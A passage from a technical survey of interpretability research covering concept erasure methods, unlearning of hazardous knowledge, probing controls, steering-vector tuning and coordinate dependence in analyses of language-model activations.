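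Hiding the weekend from all probes would cost much more. Suppose a fixed rule gives each day a new value, and the values reveal nothing about whether it is the weekend. Each value must then be equally common among weekend days and working days. Among the two weekend days its share can be only 0, 1/2 or 1, and among the five working days it must be a multiple of 1/5. The only shares that fit both are 0 and 1, so all seven days must get the same value. If the days are equally frequent, no fixed rule can completely hide the weekend without also hiding the day of the week. (A rule that involves chance could keep a little more.)

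### Erasing a concept for nonlinear probes too

Equal averages are not enough to stop nonlinear probes, so Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy. For two classes this is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

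where a and a′ are random activations from one class, b and b′ are from the other, and k is large when two activations are close. With a Gaussian k, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Strong linear signals were hard to remove this way, so the researchers got better results by applying a version of LEACE first.

They tested this combination on BERT's activations for short biographies, aiming to erase information about gender and keep information about profession. The figures are the accuracies of nonlinear probes, in percent.

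| Dimensions kept | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Baseline without activations | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Gender has two values here, so deleting one direction is enough to stop linear probes from detecting it. Saillenfest and Lemberger had to delete more than 600 directions to bring nonlinear probes close to chance, which also removed much of the information about profession.

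Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, drop the restriction to projections. They train an encoder e, which turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder d, which rebuilds x from z and the concept's label c. Training minimises

|x − d(z, c)|² + λ HSIC(z, c),

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that is zero only if z and c are independent. The decoder receives the label separately, so the code can leave out the concept, but it has to contain everything else needed to rebuild the activation.

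Their theorem assumes that the concept and some variable U, independent of the concept, together determine the activation, and that each combination of the two produces a different activation. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no probe of any kind can read the concept from the code, and no other code computed from the activation can hide the concept while preserving more information. The theorem describes an ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The assumption about U is also strong. The seven days violate it, because no variable independent of whether the day is on a weekend can supply the rest of the information about the day.

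The method kept more information than its competitors. On the BERT biographies, probes could predict profession with about 74% accuracy when gender accuracy was around 56%, which Simai and colleagues treat as chance. Profession accuracy was about 61% with the best competing method in their comparison, even though that method used profession labels and theirs didn't. For a Llama model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%.

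The code is useful for training a new classifier, but the original model's later layers can't process it. To change a running model, Simai and colleagues decode the code with a label they choose, which sets the concept to that value instead of erasing it. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average toxicity of continuations from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a steering vector reduced it to 0.076, but the text was slightly less fluent.

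*LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is computationally intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. Therefore, no number of failed probes can prove that a concept is gone.

### When the concept is correlated with something we want to keep

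An erased concept may still be readable within a group even if no linear probe can find it in the data as a whole. In the weekday example, if we already know that the day is from Thursday to Sunday, a threshold at −0.6 on the remaining axis separates Saturday (−0.43) and Sunday (0.43) from Thursday (−0.78) and Friday (−0.97) without error.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that such leakage is unavoidable when the concept is associated with a task for which linear probes should still work. Let the task divide the examples into groups 0 and 1. The covariance between activations and the concept z is then

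Cov(h, z) = C + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where C is the weighted average of the covariances within the two groups, q is the share of examples in group 1, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with the concept in each group, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average activations. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the concept is more common in one group and the groups' averages still differ, the last term isn't zero. C must cancel it, so the concept remains linearly readable in at least one group. Perfect nonlinear erasure has a similar conflict. Activations that are independent of the concept but still informative about an associated task must reveal something extra about the concept to anyone who knows the task label.

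The researchers tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs for an image model trained on X-rays. The last column is for a variant of LEACE that removes the covariance within each diagnosis group instead of the overall covariance.

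| What the probe predicts | Before | LEACE | LEACE within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, within diagnosis groups (better of linear and nonlinear) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups (linear) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung (linear) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (nonlinear) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Two common checks did not detect the leakage. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theory guarantees. A stronger probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, which looks harmless because it is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives.

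The variant restored most of the linear probe's ability to detect a collapsed lung, but it didn't reduce the leakage. Most of the leakage is nonlinear, so the theorem about covariances explains only a small part of it. Fitting LEACE on the same images used for testing, which rules out estimation error, left linear probes at just 0.564 and 0.530 within the two groups. Leakage was greater in photographs of faces, where the within-group AUROC after LEACE averaged 0.860 to 0.900 across 85 pairs of attributes, depending on the image model. Most of those pairs were only weakly associated, so nonlinear information is again the more likely explanation.

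Correlation can also make erasure damage the information we want to keep. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the interference of concept i with concept j as

1 − m_j(after erasing i) / m_j(before),

where m_j is how much a probe for concept j improves on a constant guess. They train a transformation that reduces the interference between the unwanted concept and the task, and only then erase the concept. The next table reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever combination of task class and unwanted concept has the most errors, in percent.

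| Dataset | Before | LEACE | Transformation, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5 | 13.7 | 74.5 |
| Biographies | 78.8 | 59.5 | 81.6 |
| Tweets | 39.2 | 50.5 | 58.0 |
| Online comments | 53.3 | 52.6 | 60.6 |

Waterbirds consists of photographs in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The average difference between the two backgrounds therefore includes part of the difference between the birds, and LEACE deletes both. This is the effect of the last term of the covariance formula, and here it hurts performance on the task. However, LEACE alone improved the result for tweets and barely changed it for online comments.

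Transforming the activations before erasure raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points across seven erasure methods and the four datasets. With LEACE, the results were better than those for unedited activations, so the transformation did more than prevent damage. Some of the gain may come from the task labels, which the transformation uses and LEACE doesn't. The comparison also required low leakage only to linear probes.

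### Unlearning by deleting a subspace

Abilities overlap as much as concepts do, and subspace methods for unlearning try to spare what the abilities share. In Lizzo and Heck's arithmetic experiment, gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget, cut arithmetic accuracy to 8.4%, but it also cut accuracy on a related mathematics benchmark from 50.5% to 22.5%. Deleting a subspace in selected layers cut arithmetic accuracy to 20.3% and barely affected the benchmark. Deleting the corresponding subspaces in all the candidate layers left arithmetic accuracy at 81.3%. Lizzo and Heck attribute the difference to knowledge being concentrated in certain layers, but that alone doesn't explain why editing fewer layers removed more.

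Lizzo and Heck also made models forget facts about invented authors. They compared each edited model's answers with those of a model never trained on those facts, and counted the unlearning as successful if a statistical test found no clear difference (p above 0.1). Models that unlearned the facts in English also passed this test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi, which suggests that the deleted subspace is largely independent of language. But a high p-value doesn't prove the two models are the same.

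Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, look for a subspace in the activations. They pair hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic and swap activations between them to find the parts of the model that matter most. In those parts, they take the r directions along which the pairs differ most and remove whatever overlaps with a subspace for general abilities. If the columns of Q span what is left, the edit to a weight matrix is

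W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ),

where λ sets the strength. Further training then lowers performance on the hazardous questions, while avoiding changes that would harm general abilities.

In Qwen3-8B, the average score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered the score to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. The score was about 52.4% with one direction, 41.0% with eight and 40.1% with sixteen, and adding more hardly changed it, so only a small part of the subspace is useful. Some of the knowledge must lie outside the subspace, because 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

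### Unlearning by misdirecting activations

Misdirection methods such as RMU push activations for the forget set towards a target. Dang and colleagues found that the choice of target also affects behaviour unrelated to the forgotten topic, including truthfulness, sentiment, refusal, social stereotypes, the language of the answer and instruction following.

In one experiment, the forget set covered biology and cybersecurity, and the target was a shift from negative to positive sentiment. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B labelled 13.3% of negative film reviews as positive. After unlearning, it labelled 44.9% as positive with the sentiment target and 16.8% with a random vector as the target. WMDP scores were nearly the same for both targets, 26.5% and 25.4%. Film reviews are unrelated to biology or cybersecurity, so the retrained layers must also have shifted activations for texts outside the forget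 set. Dang and colleagues see this as a risk if misused, but also as a way to give unlearned models useful traits.

They also trained models to delete a direction from the forget activations instead of adding one. Deleting the truthfulness direction lowered Zephyr's accuracy on single-answer TruthfulQA questions from 39.0% to 26.1%, while adding it raised accuracy to 44.9%. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so deleting it should do little. In the truthfulness experiment, deleting a random direction lowered WMDP accuracy only from 54.4% to 50.2%. But in the sentiment experiment it lowered WMDP accuracy to 37.7%, so the choice of deleted direction can't fully explain the forgetting.

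### What stays in the weights

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge or just prevented the model from using it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two-layer networks small enough that the knowledge can be read directly from the weights. The networks learned formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause stands for a concept, and certain neurons have large positive weights for its variables.

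The researchers applied three unlearning methods, tuned so that the network no longer recognised one clause but still recognised the others. Gradient ascent reverses training on the target clause. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data without the target clause. To see what was left, they computed the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after unlearning, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

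| Method | Distance in neurons that detect clauses | Returns after training on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | In some runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | In most runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | Never |

The first two methods left the clause's pattern of weights almost intact and changed just enough to stop the network from responding to it. Training on other clauses could then restore that response, and the weights moved back along almost exactly the path they had taken during unlearning. Kodama and colleagues conclude that random drift poorly explains the return. Larger models may behave differently, and the study didn't test RMU or subspace methods.

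### Three tests of removal

Claims that a concept is "gone" can refer to three different tests:

| Test | What it examines | How the concept can remain despite a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't say it | Answers | The weights still hold the knowledge, but the model no longer uses it |
| A probe can't read it | Activations, usually at one layer | Another kind of probe, another layer or a smaller group reveals it |
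| It doesn't return after further training | Weights | The training was too short or used unsuitable data |

LEACE is designed for the second test, and only for linear probes. It leaves the weights unchanged, so switching off the edit restores the concept. Even with the edit in place, the model may still express the concept, because a later MLP block could recover it as the probe does, by squaring the weekday coordinate.

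RMU is designed for the first test. If it moved the activations for all the forget texts to exactly the same point, even a nonlinear probe at that layer couldn't tell the texts apart. But the layers before the retrained ones would be unchanged, so a probe there could still tell them apart. The networks trained with gradient ascent and task vectors passed the first test completely but often failed the third.

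The third test also needs a comparison, because a model that never knew a concept can learn it from suitable data. A concept's return is evidence of leftover knowledge only if the concept returns faster than such a model would learn it, or if the new training data don't contain it. The small networks that recovered a clause by training on other clauses meet the second condition. Das and Roy report that hazardous knowledge returned more slowly after their method than after other unlearning methods, but that strong enough training partly restored it. When that training covers the hazardous subject, some of the recovery may be new learning.

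## Which disagreements have causes other than shape?

Two methods can disagree about a concept because they assume different shapes for it, but they usually differ in other ways too. To find out whether shape is responsible, we can change the assumed shape while keeping the model, layer, data, training objective and amount of tuning the same. If the disagreement doesn't shrink, something else is causing it. Few comparisons change only the assumed shape. For example, when Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line, they also changed how much of the activation they replaced.

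A disagreement that shrinks may still have a cause other than shape. For example, a nonlinear probe with enough data should succeed whatever the concept's shape. We therefore need to check whether some other change would have removed the disagreement.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. Linear probes on OthelloGPT, a network trained on Othello moves, did poorly at telling black discs from white ones but almost perfectly at telling the current player's discs ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study of the network, reports that nonlinear probes could tell black from white well.

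*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels from colours to owners. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Labels | Probe | First of eight depths | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9 | 99.6 |

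*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same results for "mine" and "yours", with accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5%.

Changing the labels from black and white to mine and yours removed the disagreement, even though the boundary stayed flat. With only the black and white labels, shape seems to explain the disagreement, because bending the boundary raised the best accuracy from 75.0% to 98.7%. The two labelings differ by whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when mt = 1, so black discs are at (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at the other two corners of the square. No line can separate them, but a nonlinear probe can by multiplying m by t.

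The linear probes for black and white may have detected little more than which squares were empty. Averaged over a full game, about 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would score about 73%.

Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by adding the probe directions at every layer, for example to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without steering to 0.10. The earlier method, which used nonlinear probes and several steps of optimisation, averaged 0.12 errors. Adding a direction therefore works about as well as the more complicated method, provided that researchers define the concept the way the network represents it.

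### One analogy test or another

Results can also change when researchers keep the method but change the test questions. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The method subtracts the vector for a from the vector for b, adds the vector for c, and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Both tests use this method, which treats a relation as a fixed displacement, so a change in the assumed shape can't explain the gap.

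The smaller test, the Google analogy test, covers 14 kinds of relation. According to *Embedding Words in Non-Vector Space with Unsupervised Graph Learning* (2020), 56.7% of the test's questions about meaning concern capitals and countries, which is about a quarter of the whole test. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the larger test, BATS, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, so no single relation dominates. *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) notes that relations between a word and its derivatives, such as "teach" and "teacher", and dictionary relations, such as synonymy, remained difficult even with balanced data.

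A correct answer to an analogy question doesn't prove that the relation is a displacement. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measures whether the displacements within real pairs are more similar to one another than those within mismatched pairs. Real relations scored above chance, but relations of meaning scored low, and the measure ranked the embeddings differently than analogy accuracy did. The paper suggests that some embeddings do well on factual relations because whole categories of words lie close together. If all countries are in one place and all capitals in another, the step from France to Rome is almost the same as the step from France to Paris. Adding either step to Japan leads to the capitals, and the answer is correct as long as Tokyo is the nearest one.

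### How much of the answer comes from the probe

A flexible probe may score well because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe a second task with random labels. If the real task is to name parts of speech, they assign each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. The probe can only learn these labels word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

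Hewitt and Liang tested a nonlinear probe on the early language model ELMo. It reached 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was only 4.5 points. Linear probes with similar accuracy were more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but much less selective, so researchers could disagree about which layer represents parts of speech better.

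*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reads information out of a model by prompting it. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. One explanation is that the activations contain the word's identity, which is enough to predict its random label. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the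 activations. This penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule.

A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

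Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use control tasks to study when models learn concepts. They examined 12 concepts, including parts of speech, named entity types and word frequency, at 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained a linear probe and a control probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint, and used selectivity to measure how readable each concept was.

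They also used the control probes to correct a measure of how strongly the training loss depends on a concept. The gradient of the loss shows which changes to an activation would affect the loss most. Let π be the share of the gradients' squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by a probe's weights. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would contain k/d on average, so they compute

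log₂(π / (k/d))

for the real probe and subtract the same quantity for the control probe. They call the result Concept Energy. A value of 1 means that the real probe's subspace exceeds the random share by twice as large a factor as the control probe's does.

When the researchers trained part-of-speech probes on 1/64 of the data, the peak of the uncorrected measure roughly tripled, but the peak of Concept Energy, the corrected measure, stayed almost the same. Without the correction, a poorly trained probe would have made the concept seem more important to the loss.

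Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. With raw probe scores instead of selectivity, the count was 10 in both models. The definition of the peak affected the counts more. Using the highest peak instead of the first lowered them to 8 and 7, and using the point where half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated lowered them to 4 in both.

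Selectivity was negative throughout training for two grammatical concepts: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's structure. Both depend on the rest of the sentence, so they are harder for a probe to read than a random label attached to a word. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't mean the model lacks a concept. Selectivity can also exceed the real probe's score, as it did for word frequency, where the test words were absent from the training set and the control probe did worse than predicting the average. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same task. If a nonlinear probe beats a linear one but loses its advantage once we subtract the control scores, we have little reason to attribute the gap to shape.

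### The cost of tuning

Steering with one vector requires choosing a layer and a strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how much this choice matters for 20 traits and styles, such as hedging, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each concept and layer, they averaged 500 activation differences from five pairs of instructions and 100 questions. A language model then rated answers to 100 new questions for the concept and for coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the steering score was the average of the two ratings.

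For each concept, an automated search tried 50 combinations of layer and strength, and the researchers repeated it three times. The search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score found in a run. Limiting it to the 15 layers where the differences at the end of the prompt agreed most in direction cut the average to 8.2 trials and changed the best score by 0.16 points. But the limit noticeably lowered the score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

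The best layer and strength varied widely between concepts. In Llama, a professional tone worked best at layer 5 with a strength of 1, hedging at layer 44 with 2.5, and themes of darkness at layer 29 with 4.5. A researcher who used layer 30 and a strength of 2 for every concept could easily conclude that some of them have no good direction. Even a regular grid can miss good settings. In Gemma-3-27B, the automated search needed only about 15 trials on average to find better settings than a 39-point grid.

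Robertson and colleagues conclude that a useful vector usually exists and that the main obstacle is the amount of searching needed to find it. Their results support this only in part, because the best direction also depended on the question. The question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and the interaction between the two for 42%. Concepts whose direction changed more from question to question had lower best scores even after the search (correlation −0.46). The study didn't search equally extensively for a subspace or a curve, so shape could still explain the remaining difficulty. The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because the study chose the search settings on the same 100 questions it used for the final score.

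Scores also depend on which language model judges the answers. Robertson and colleagues had three models rate the same answers from Gemma-3-27B, and the average concept scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. The judges mostly agreed on which settings were better, but two papers with different judges could report very different scores for the same method.

### When the object changes during an analysis

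Disagreements can also arise when researchers start with one kind of mathematical object and draw a conclusion about another. Yao and colleagues audited published studies for this switch. Besides the refusal experiments of Arditi and others, they cite a 2024 paper by Bhalla and others that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to activations and compares their directions by cosine similarity. Both the addition and the comparison depend on how one chooses to measure lengths and angles.

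Li and others steered models towards truth by adding vectors to the activations of attention heads. They used probes to choose the heads, then compared two vectors to add, the probe weights and the mean difference. They scaled each vector to length 1 and multiplied it by the spread of the activations along it. This scaling sets how far the activations move, but it doesn't justify moving them in the direction of the probe weights.

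Other disagreements come from the lengths of the vectors. Contrastive activation addition equalises vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer in later layers. A related method, Activation Addition, leaves the lengths unchanged. If a concept's vector has length 3 at one layer and 12 at another, a coefficient of 2 moves the activation by 6 at the first layer and 24 at the second. Comparing coefficients between papers can therefore be misleading. Wollschläger and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their refusal directions to the length of the mean difference.

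Researchers may also change where they read a vector without saying so. They often reuse a direction from one layer at another because the vectors in both layers have the same number of entries, but an entry may not mean the same thing in both. Another case is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of the key vectors stored for attention, based on the cosines between them. Some changes to a model's weights can alter these cosines without changing its normal outputs, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two otherwise equivalent models. Yao and colleagues dispute that these angles explain what the model computes, but they don't dispute that KeyDiff works.

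The problem can also lie in a single step of a longer procedure. SVCCA, a method for comparing the representations of two networks, first discards directions with little variance, then does a calculation that gives the same result however we stretch the axes. The whole procedure still depends on the scale of the axes, because stretching a low-variance direction tenfold could keep it from being discarded.

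The audit examines methods without repeating the experiments, so we don't know how many conclusions would change. The shortcut sometimes works, as when Nanda and colleagues added probe weights to OthelloGPT's activations and the network's predictions changed as intended.

Authors can avoid most of these problems without using group theory. They can say what kind of object they found, name the layer and position they read, and explain any conversion between objects. Yao and colleagues also recommend checking the whole procedure and stating the conclusion that holds under the widest range of coordinate changes. For example, two subspaces that share a line still share one after we stretch the axes, but perpendicular lines may no longer be perpendicular. For refusal, the authors could report their two results separately, or say which inner product connects them and why it is the right one.
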